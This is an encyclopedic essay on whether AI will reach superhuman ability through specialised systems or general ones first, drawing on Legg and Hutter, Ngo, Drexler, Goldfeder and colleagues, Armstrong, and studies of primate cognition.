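# Narrow-first and general-first paths to advanced AI, and the risks of each

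## What "narrow first" and "general first" mean

Narrow-first and general-first are two possible orders in which artificial intelligence (AI) could reach and then pass human ability. On a narrow-first path, AI systems far exceed humans in single fields, such as chess or drug design, before any system is broadly competent. On a general-first path, AI systems become broadly competent first, and developers then build on that competence to reach superhuman skill in single fields. Researchers who study the dangers of very capable AI care about the order because a system that far exceeds humans in one field may need different safeguards from one that is passable in many.

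A specialised system (called narrow AI in older writing) performs well only on one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A general system performs well across many different tasks, including some it was not trained on. Generality is a matter of degree. It also differs from human-level ability, since a system could handle many kinds of problems and still do worse than a competent adult on most of them.

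### Intelligence and superintelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), they collected and examined more than 70 other definitions. An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives signals in return. An environment is whatever the agent acts on, which includes almost any game, puzzle or test.

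Legg and Hutter turn the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ that a computer could in principle simulate

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect to earn in environment μ, which can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, halving it for each extra bit of description. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

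Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight because it is fairly complex, and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after each observation, picks the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. They also point out that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. The formula is not a practical test, because no program can compute K exactly.

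*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition requires breadth, so a program that beats everyone at a single game does not qualify. Some authors do speak of narrow superintelligence, but others dispute the usage. "Superhuman specialised system" is a less contentious name for such a program.

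### Training for each task, or training for breadth

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) describes two ways a system can become good at many tasks, the task-based approach and the generalisation-based approach. Under the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it is to perform. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology for which engineers must still design each application separately, such as a lamp, a motor or a telephone. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system handles new tasks with little or no training on them by reusing what it learned elsewhere.

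His example of generalisation is GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a large collection of text. It then achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks, without further training on any of them. Earlier language systems had scored well only after training on the particular task and data set. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, showed a wider range of such abilities.

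*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the same contrast with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere and work out how to avoid rush-hour traffic.

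Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because people can divide up tasks in different ways. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained by playing against itself and then played humans, who have different strategies and styles. This could count as one task, or as two similar tasks with generalisation from one to the other. Running a company differs much more from any task a developer could train an AI on directly, and Ngo expects jobs this broad to require generalisation.

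The word "system" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either a training method or the player that the method produces. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that a variant of the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke records in chess, and that the method did well at Atari video games too. The method is more general than anything in Deep Blue, but a player it produces may still know only one game.

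### How developers make a current model

Today's large language models go through both kinds of training, one after the other. In pre-training, which comes first, the model works through a very large body of text, predicting each next piece. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The text covers subjects as varied as law, cooking and computer code, so a model that predicts it well must pick up something about each.

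In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a learner that notices can earn more by switching its guess. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning after pre-training, on many specific tasks whose results they can check, such as programming problems.

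A current model is therefore a hybrid in Ngo's terms. Pre-training pushes it towards generalisation, while reinforcement learning on a chosen set of tasks pushes it towards specialisation. The strength of that second push depends on transfer, which is the gain or loss on one task caused by training on another. If practice at programming also improves a model's legal reasoning, then even training that looks narrow makes the model more general.

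The result is commonly a system with a jagged profile, superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can nearly always count the objects on a table, but we can't safely assume the same of a jagged system.

### Performance against breadth

"Position: Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems separately by performance and breadth. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance has five levels above a baseline of "no AI". From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system is rated at a given level if it reaches that level on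 most cognitive tasks, though it may perform at a higher level on some.

| Performance | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5: better than every human | AlphaFold | |
| Level 4: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | |
| Level 3: at least the 90th percentile | | |
| Level 2: at least the 50th percentile | | Frontier model of late 2026 (a cautious estimate) |
| Level 1: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | | GPT-3 (at most) |

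The two entries under "narrow" come from Morris and colleagues, who call their placements approximate. AlphaFold is a DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. GPT-3 does not appear in their grid, but they put the stronger chatbots of 2023, including ChatGPT, at Level 1, so GPT-3 can hardly rank higher. Those chatbots wrote short essays and simple code competently but remained at the lowest level for mathematics and factual accuracy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) still places systems of about 2024 at Level 1 on this scheme.

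A frontier model of late 2026, meaning one of today's most capable general models, is harder to place. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a September paper on how alien the workings of language models may be, relays an account of systems that are becoming capable of scientific research, computer use and cybersecurity work, and that exceed humans in some ways and differ from them in others. Such a model seems to fit Level 2, with much stronger abilities in some areas, but this is only an estimate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

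Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the two-column layout makes generality a yes-or-no property, and they propose five levels of breadth instead, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Five levels fit Ngo's spectrum better, because two columns can't show that one specialised system is broader than another, and a narrow-first path would consist largely of such differences.

Researchers also disagree about what breadth is. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, not how it does it, although they count learning new skills among the tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares would judge generality more by how much a system can learn than by what it already knows. A model that had memorised a vast number of routes, as Alice did, might score well on the grid but have little generality in their sense.

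### The objection to a straight line

Much writing on AI assumes that progress will go from narrow systems to human-level general ones, and then to superintelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI would steadily become less narrow as engineers combined methods into more complex designs. Bostrom described machines that start far below human level, roughly match it, and eventually far exceed the combined intellect of humanity.

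In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2026) contrasts this with savant systems, which surpass humans in some abilities and fall well short in others. Chatbots are among her examples. They are past the calculator-like intelligence of chess programs, but developers would have to "dumb down" some of their skills to make them match an ordinary person. On her account, superintelligence could arrive without any earlier AI that resembles a normal human across ordinary cognitive tasks, so anyone waiting for such an AI as a warning sign may be caught off guard.

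Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take the criticism further. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", combining superhuman insight with baffling errors, sometimes within one field. Their main argument is that general intelligence varies along a huge number of dimensions, so any reduction to a single scale is arbitrary. Someone could list every type of mental task, give each a weight and combine a system's scores into one figure, but another list with other weights would be just as defensible and could produce a very different figure.

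Legg and Hutter's formula gives a single figure, but only because they chose to weight environments by simplicity. Someone interested in curing disease would weight them differently. So the objection counts against claims such as "this model is 80 per cent of the way to human level".

This objection is weaker against Bostrom's definition. A system that beats humans at every task on the list scores higher under any set of positive weights, and "virtually all domains" is close to that standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless think a mixed profile is much more likely than superiority in virtually all tasks, because machines have a different architecture from ours. That difference alone isn't enough to show this, since a system could have very uneven abilities and still beat humans at every task. Their case also depends on abilities being only weakly correlated. In human test scores, psychologists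 find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Whether AI systems have anything similar is an empirical question.

### Three questions in one

The question "Will narrow or general AI come first?" may be about arrival (which kind of system appears first), construction (how developers get to a general system) or danger (at what point a system could do very serious harm).

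Narrow AI literally arrived first, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov long before any program could hold a conversation on an arbitrary subject. The order is still an open question in fields with large consequences, such as weapons design or AI research itself. Whether general systems will be built from specialised ones is a separate question, because specialised systems might come first and turn out to be a dead end, with general systems growing from other methods. There is also more than one possible threshold for danger. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AI that is somewhat better overall than the best individual humans from superintelligence, with which no group of humans could compete, and hold that the lesser kind could be enough to cause human extinction.

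An invented case shows how the answers can differ for a single system. A laboratory pre-trains a model on a wide range of text, which gives it middling ability in every area. It then applies months of reinforcement learning in chemical engineering, until the model outperforms every human chemical engineer, while its ethical reasoning stays where it was. The laboratory took a general-first path in both arrival and construction, because breadth arrived before superhuman chemistry and came from generalisation. But the serious danger began with one sharpened skill. Morris and colleagues give this combination, strong chemical engineering ahead of strong ethical reasoning, as a reason why the order of skills matters for safety.

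Eric Drexler defends the reverse mixture in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that automating research and development is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. He says this route does not rely on general agents, which are systems that can pursue goals in many kinds of situations. Someone who accepts his claim can expect general agents to arrive eventually and still think the first serious danger will come before they do.

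## Theoretical arguments about which path is easier

### Jobs with too few examples

Ngo's case for the general-first path starts from a shortage of data. Ngo takes the job of chief executive as his example, and his reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Training a system directly on a task takes a great many examples. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps, even for tasks far simpler than running a company.
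2. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the industry, the firm's size and culture, its rivals and the government. Nobody can simulate all of that, and there are too few chief executives to supply the examples.
3. Skills learned on tasks with plenty of data can carry over to tasks with little.
4. So the first AI that runs a company well will have learned most of what it needs from other tasks.

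He applies the same reasoning to entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who transform their fields. His evidence that skills carry over comes from people, who learn almost everything they get from evolution and childhood through tasks other than paid work. A developer might imitate this by training an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world, hoping it develops habits of planning and learning that also work outside the simulation.

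In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022), Ngo says that a system working in a narrow field can memorise rules of thumb. Memorising stops working when tasks are long, varied or short of data, because the system then has to learn more from less data. Longer tasks make the shortage worse. An agent practising without a break can attempt a five-minute task about a hundred thousand times in a year, but a year-long task only once.

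Ngo was confident in 2020 that the task-based approach would produce superhuman self-driving cars well before the generalisation-based approach did. He thought it might also automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics, given the right data. He conceded that an enormous engineering effort, with help from other task-based AIs, could directly train an AI to work as a chief executive, but he expected generalising systems to do that job sooner.

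The shortage of examples is hard to dispute, but it shows only that direct training will struggle. The argument also requires that training on something else will succeed, which depends on how well skills carry over from one task to another.

The argument is also limited to jobs with little data, and some fields with large consequences have plenty. A program can generate its own chess games, and a computer can check a mathematical proof or run code without waiting for a human to judge the result. Someone could accept everything Ngo says about chief executives and still expect superhuman specialised systems in mathematics or programming long before any AI could run a company.

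### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report describes a future of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), in which no single system has to do the chief executive's job. A service is an AI system that uses bounded resources to perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or checking the design of a bridge.

Drexler argues that people value AI for doing particular jobs, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient, and that no single job requires every skill an AI could have. New jobs keep turning up, so there must also be a way to produce new skills. But developing AI systems is itself a service, and AI can do more and more of it. A collection of services that includes developing new ones can therefore cover everything a general agent could do. Drexler treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

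He also thinks general agents are harder to build. A general agent needs all the same abilities, plus the means to coordinate them and acquire new ones, within one autonomous, self-modifying system. He sees little benefit in combining everything this way. He thinks services can be developed through ordinary engineering, whereas general agents require conceptual breakthroughs. He expects services to come first, but he also expects somebody to build general agents eventually unless others actively prevent it, since advanced services would make the job easier.

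Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, partly agrees. He finds it plausible that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman general system. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he doubts that a collection of services could compete with a unified system once one can be built.

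Ngo argues that many complex tasks do not split into separate parts. To write his comments, he had to keep revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas while drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. He can't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He also argues that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it is probably easier to build those faculties once, in one system, and easier still if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. Finally, something has to combine the services for new kinds of tasks. That coordinator would need a broad understanding of the world, and so would have much of the generality that Drexler hoped to avoid.

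Drexler's report offers a partial answer. A general agent has to integrate its skills somehow, and calling it one agent does not explain how. Whatever mechanism integrates skills inside the agent could presumably connect separate services too. Many skills also probably have little to do with one another. For example, a service for organic chemistry would gain little from close contact with one for ancient Greek.

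Ngo replies that he accepts a system with parts but objects to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, each part's role. In end-to-end training, developers give feedback on the final result and an algorithm adjusts the whole system at once, so the parts come to fit together. Ngo pointed out that in 2019 this approach already outperformed more structured designs on fairly simple tasks. If developers trained a network of services this way, the boundaries between the services would blur. He says the term "service" would then mean little, since it could equally apply to each lobe of the human brain.

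Drexler's order of events could still be right, because a structured collection of services may need less data and computing power than end-to-end training. In that case, services would be able to do each difficult task first, and unified systems would replace them later.

### Specialisation under finite resources

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a different case for specialists. Every system has limited memory, computing power and training time, and whatever it uses for one task it can't use for another. Competition favors the system that does a given job best. They conclude that the strongest systems will be specialists, and that a protein-folding system that also has to fold laundry will probably lose to one that only folds proteins.

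They support this with an analogy from ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They also point to machine learning, where training on several tasks at once can cause negative transfer, in which the tasks compete for the model's capacity or push its parameters in opposite directions, and performance falls. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, did so well partly because its developers designed and trained it for that one task.

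Goldfeder and colleagues also anticipate an objection from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They accept the lesson, and agree that developers will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but they argue that a system that concentrates on proteins will still work better on proteins.

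Their conclusion depends not only on scarcity but also on effort spent on one task being mostly useless for others. They acknowledge that this isn't always so, since joint training can improve performance when tasks share an underlying structure. Models that route queries don't clearly support their position either. Such a model specialises internally, but it is still one model that handles very different requests, and its developers did not build it by assembling finished specialists.

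### Are people general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, in part, that even humans are specialists. They consider Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history, good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers beat him easily.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that the argument rests on a confusion between general intelligence and universal intelligence, which is Legg and Hutter's term for ability across all computable environments. They say the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine is, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. With enough time, memory and data, they argue, a brain could learn anything computable.

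Goldfeder and colleagues answer that this is far from obvious and would miss the point even if true. They argue that real people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

Both claims could be true, since one is about a brain with unlimited resources and the other is about a brain with limited ones. Neither helps much in judging which kind of AI is easier to build. Most possible problems are arbitrary tables of inputs and outputs that nobody will ever want to solve, so it doesn't matter to a developer if a system fails at them. The useful comparison is between specialised and general systems on the problems people actually have.

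### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is about search. An algorithm tries candidate solutions from a finite set, sees the score of each and never tries the same one twice. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂:

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all possible problems f

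A problem f assigns a score to every candidate. The algorithm has tried m candidates so far, and d is the list of their scores. P is the probability of getting that list, given the problem, the number of tries and the algorithm. The equation means that if every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms have the same chance of getting any particular list of scores. Averaged over all problems, a clever method therefore does no better than random guessing.

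For example, if each of three drawers either holds a coin or is empty, there are eight possible arrangements. Anna opens the drawers from the left and Ben opens them from the right. Each of them finds a coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two and on the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no coins, so neither method is better across all eight.

Suppose instead that whenever a drawer holds a coin, every drawer to its right holds one too. This leaves four possible fillings: no coins, a coin in the right-hand drawer, coins in the two right-hand drawers, and coins in all three. Ben now finds a coin on his first try whenever there is one, while Anna may need one, two or three tries. Ben is using the same method as before, and he has an advantage because the problems now share a pattern that suits it.

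The online essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* points out that the theorem holds only if shuffling the candidates would leave the distribution of problems unchanged. Real problems do not meet this strong condition. Similar molecules often behave in similar ways, arithmetic works the same in accounting and astronomy, and contracts and recipes use the same grammar. A system that exploits these regularities can beat blind guessing in many fields at once without contradicting the theorem.

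This limits what Goldfeder and colleagues can conclude from the theorem. They use it against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable, but few people hope to build such a system. The theorem does not even count against Legg and Hutter's measure, which gives simpler environments more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues also object to that measure on the grounds that no system with finite resources could do well across every computable environment, but this objection doesn't depend on the theorem.

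In his 2014 online essay *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong finds the No Free Lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, because nobody needs an AI that performs well in every environment. But he wonders whether a more restrictive result might be true, in which a generalist would do far worse than specialists even across the fields we care about. He offers no proof, and he still thinks general intelligence is possible.

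### Is an adaptable system a general one?

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills.

This sounds a lot like a general system, since Ngo's generalisation-based approach is meant to provide fast adaptation. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They disagree with him mainly about whether to call this "general" and whether to use human performance as the benchmark.

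They also recommend starting with broad training. They favour self-supervised learning because specialising in many different tasks requires generic knowledge. In self-supervised learning, a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of it from others, as language models do in pre-training. They also favour world models, internal simulations that a system can use to plan. The system develops specialised skill afterwards, by adapting to a particular task.

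Some of the disagreement is substantive. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results from a variety of models and modules, and reject the idea of one architecture for everything. They think language models that predict one piece of text at a time are a poor basis for long tasks, because errors build up as the output grows. A system with finite capacity might also have to give up one skill to excel at another, in which case a single adaptable learner would produce many separate specialists. But their argument mostly supports specialised products, and their view of how developers get to those products is closer to the general-first camp's than their title suggests.

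### When one strong skill is worth more

Armstrong's essay includes a small numerical model in which the specialist comes out ahead. An AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three scores. Armstrong then supposes that three different AIs take equal effort to build:

| Profile | Power |
|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
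| (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |

Armstrong calculates a system's power by multiplying its scores. He chose a product because Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, had argued from evolution that specialised minds tend to lose out to more general ones. Multiplication favours balance, and a single zero leaves a system with no power, however high its other scores are. Even so, the most specialised system is the most powerful. If the scores were added instead, the totals would be 30, 45 and 110, and the specialist would win by even more.

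The result depends on the assumption of equal effort. If the effort that produces (100, 5, 5) could produce a balanced system with 14 in each ability, the balanced system would have a power of 2,744 and would win. Armstrong offers possible reasons, but no measurements, for why the effort required might favor his conclusion. For instance, strong social ability might be fairly easy to build but delicate, so that adding spatial ability spoils it.

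He also has to assume that specialists combine badly. In his example, joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) yields only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, so two specialists together would be weaker than one alone. If they combined perfectly, keeping the better score for each ability, they would yield (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Drexler's collection of services, the other main version of the narrow-first path, needs something close to this second case, so the poor combination that makes a lone specialist the best choice in Armstrong's model would work against it.

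Armstrong concludes that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one area. The winning AI in his example is therefore only partly specialised. A pure chess program would score zero on most abilities, so even the winner's low scores of 5 require some abilities that it would have to acquire outside its specialty.

### Sharing the cost of breadth

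Cost may also depend on how many tasks a developer wants to automate. Suppose a general system costs G to build and then a for each task it is adapted to, while a specialist built from scratch costs s. For n tasks, the general system costs G + an in total and the specialists cost sn. The general system is cheaper when:

n > G / (s − a)

With the invented figures G = 1,000, s = 10 and a = 1, the threshold is 1,000 / 9, or about 111.1 tasks. For 111 tasks, the specialists are slightly cheaper, at 1,110 against 1,111 for the general system. For 112 tasks, the general system is cheaper, at 1,112 against 1,120, and its advantage grows by 9 with each further task.

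*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after Drexler's report, gives a more extreme example. If every task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If general intelligence instead costs $999 billion once, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task, the two approaches cost the same for a single task. For two tasks, the general route costs $1.001 trillion and the narrow route costs $2 trillion, and soon nearly everything is worth automating with the general system.

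The example is so one-sided because its general system costs slightly less than one specialist, whereas in the invented figures above it costs as much as a hundred specialists. The post supports its assumption with the example of foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks with relatively little computing power. Drexler wrote his report before this practice had spread, and the post's main criticism is that the report left them out.

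The post acknowledges that the change may be less sudden than its example suggests, because generality increases gradually. It estimates that developers may need 100,000 to 10 billion times more training computation to get from a model barely general enough to automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything.

Even when the general route is cheaper overall, specialists can still arrive first. With the invented figures, a developer who has only 500 to spend can afford fifty specialists but no general system. Tim Tyler, in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, similarly expects narrow projects to earn money sooner, which brings them more funding and better hardware. His candidates for the first superintelligent machine are search engines, investment firms and government security services. He also thinks such projects would be wise to avoid tasks that human brains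 do well. But he says that excelling at these organisations' problems will take considerable breadth, so he is describing a narrow start that leads to a general system. The argument is much weaker if investors are willing to pay for breadth in advance.

Running costs favour specialised products. A large general model is expensive to use, so a company that only wants translation has good reason to adapt one and then shrink it as far as the job allows. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts this for translation but not for the work of a chief executive, which may need all the breadth available. An economy could therefore be full of narrow systems, much as Drexler imagined, even though developers had taken a general-first path and derived them all from a few general models.

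### One mechanism or many tools

Nearly all these arguments depend on what general intelligence consists of. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* contrasts two possibilities. General intelligence might be compact, meaning that one efficient method works on most real-world problems, or it might be an ensemble of many narrow methods with a mechanism that chooses among them and combines their results.

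If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at predicting in one field should get better in many others, and money spent on its core method should pay off in all of them. If intelligence is an ensemble, getting better at forecasting the weather would do little to improve a system's medical diagnoses. According to the essay, progress would be considerably slower in an ensemble world. Strongly superhuman general systems might never be worth the expense, because each field would need separate work and the returns within a field might shrink quickly.

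The essay leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave a person unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer disorder has the reverse effect. But people blind from birth use brain areas normally devoted to vision to read braille or hear words, which suggests a more flexible way of learning. The brain is also only one example, and evolution may have produced an ensemble early and had no route to anything simpler.

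A commenter on the essay objects that there are three possibilities. A system might apply one process to everything, have a fixed set of tools, or make new tools as it needs them. The commenter thinks people are mostly a mixture of the last two, and the author replies that the ensemble was meant to include toolmaking. This matters for the choice of path because anything that makes a toolmaker better at making tools should help it learn both chess and chemistry, even though it may need separate practice at each.

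There may be no sharp line between tools and systems that understand. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky regards GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns, while Ngo thinks there is a continuous range between memorising patterns and general intelligence, because a system that has to absorb more and more patterns must start to understand them at a higher level. If Ngo is right, developers could reach general intelligence by training on ever broader data, without first discovering how it works.

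The cost formula shows roughly how much depends on this. With a fixed set of tools, adapting a general system to a new task would cost nearly as much as building a specialist. If the adaptation cost, a, rises from 1 to 9 in the invented example, the general system becomes cheaper only above 1,000 tasks instead of 111. Specialists would then probably come first in most fields. A good toolmaker keeps the adaptation cost low, which favours building the general learner first and refining it afterwards. A single compact method would also keep that cost low, but only once somebody has found it. If that took decades of research, superhuman specialised systems could accumulate in the meantime, and the general system that eventually overtook them might draw very little on them.

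## What the evolution of intelligence shows

### Two readings of one history

Ngo uses humans as an example of how skills carry over to new tasks. Natural selection shaped human brains for finding food, avoiding predators and getting along in a group, yet people can also audit companies and design bridges. On this reading, general ability came first, and the specialised skills that employers pay for came later.

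On the opposite reading, which starts much earlier, specialised mechanisms accumulated for most of evolutionary history and broad intelligence appeared only at the end. Animals could see, move and find food hundreds of millions of years before humans could do algebra, and many animal abilities are narrow. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) mentions birds with an exceptional memory for hidden food, homing pigeons that navigate very well and bees with a complex system of communication.

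In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec used this long history to explain why programmers could make a computer play draughts like a competent adult but could not make a robot see and move like a one-year-old. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection had refined perception and movement for an immense time, whereas abstract reasoning was so recent that people were still bad at it. A machine therefore had much less to match in reasoning than in walking across a room. The paradox helps predict which skills machines will match first, but it doesn't settle whether one system will have many of those skills or only one.

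Both readings are right about the tasks they are based on. General ability came first for modern jobs, while specialised mechanisms came first for seeing, walking and foraging. A weak kind of generality is also very old, since even sea slugs and fruit flies can learn to connect a signal with a punishment. Like the crude learner that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue, these animals can learn a little about many things but not much about any of them. Evolution therefore offers no single order to copy, because weak general learning and strong specialised mechanisms appeared early and strong general intelligence appeared late.

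### One set of tests for children and apes

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes. Herrmann and colleagues compared two explanations of what the extra size is for. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes people better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people evolved special social skills for learning from others, and children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set humans apart.

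The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children this young because school and writing would have had little influence on them. Ten tasks concerned the physical world. In one, the experimenter hid a reward under a cup and then switched the cups around, and in another the participant needed a stick to reach the reward. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following a person's gaze.

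| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | about 33–36% | about 33–36% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because participants could score a third or a half on some tasks by guessing, but the pattern is clear. The children and chimpanzees did not differ reliably on the physical tasks overall, and each group did better on some of them. Chimpanzees were better at keeping track of the switched cups, adding quantities and using the stick. The children did better than both ape species on five of the six social tasks.

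Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than other apes. If they are right, a fairly specialised ability, learning from other people, made broad ability possible. Human intelligence would then have been built narrow-first, though in an unusual way, because the specialty was a means of acquiring other skills. A superhuman chess program has no comparable specialty, but a language model in pre-training has something closer to one, because it learns from what a great many people have written.

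The experiment's limits affect this conclusion. A human ran every test, which may have made the social tasks easier for the children than for the apes. Chimpanzees also seem to have more social understanding than they showed in the tests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees knew an object was gone, but looked in anticipation at the place where another individual wrongly believed it was.

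Results from monkeys make these findings harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. The monkeys' lineage separated from that of apes and humans 24 to 29 million years ago, and their brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, but their results were largely comparable to those of the apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks.

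This could mean that social ability changed little from monkeys to apes and then increased rapidly in the human line, which would fit the cultural hypothesis. It could also mean that the tasks are poor at detecting differences between other primates. Schmitt and colleagues raise this second possibility because the original tasks were meant to find skills particular to humans. Their sample of 18 monkeys is also small.

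Researchers have since used all or part of the battery on many other animals, including lemurs and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, a 2020 review. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens perform much like great apes on both physical and social tasks. The last common ancestor of birds and primates lived more than 300 million years ago, so a similar range of abilities probably evolved separately in the two lines. This makes moderate breadth look less like an accident of primate evolution.

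### Whether abilities evolve together

Comparing a few species can show where they differ, but not whether abilities usually increase together. To test this, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*. They counted published reports of five kinds of behaviour: inventing something new, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving companions. They adjusted the counts for other differences, such as how much each species had been studied.

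Primate species with many reports of one ability, such as tool use, tended to have many reports of others, such as deception, so a single general factor accounted for much of the variation. Abilities that had evolved separately would not have to correlate in this way. The factor rose with brain volume and with performance in laboratory learning tests. Reader and colleagues infer that high general intelligence evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes.

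The evidence on primate tool use comes mostly from a few unusual groups. Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 per cent of recorded cases, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*. Their rate of tool use is still far above the primate average after correcting for research effort.

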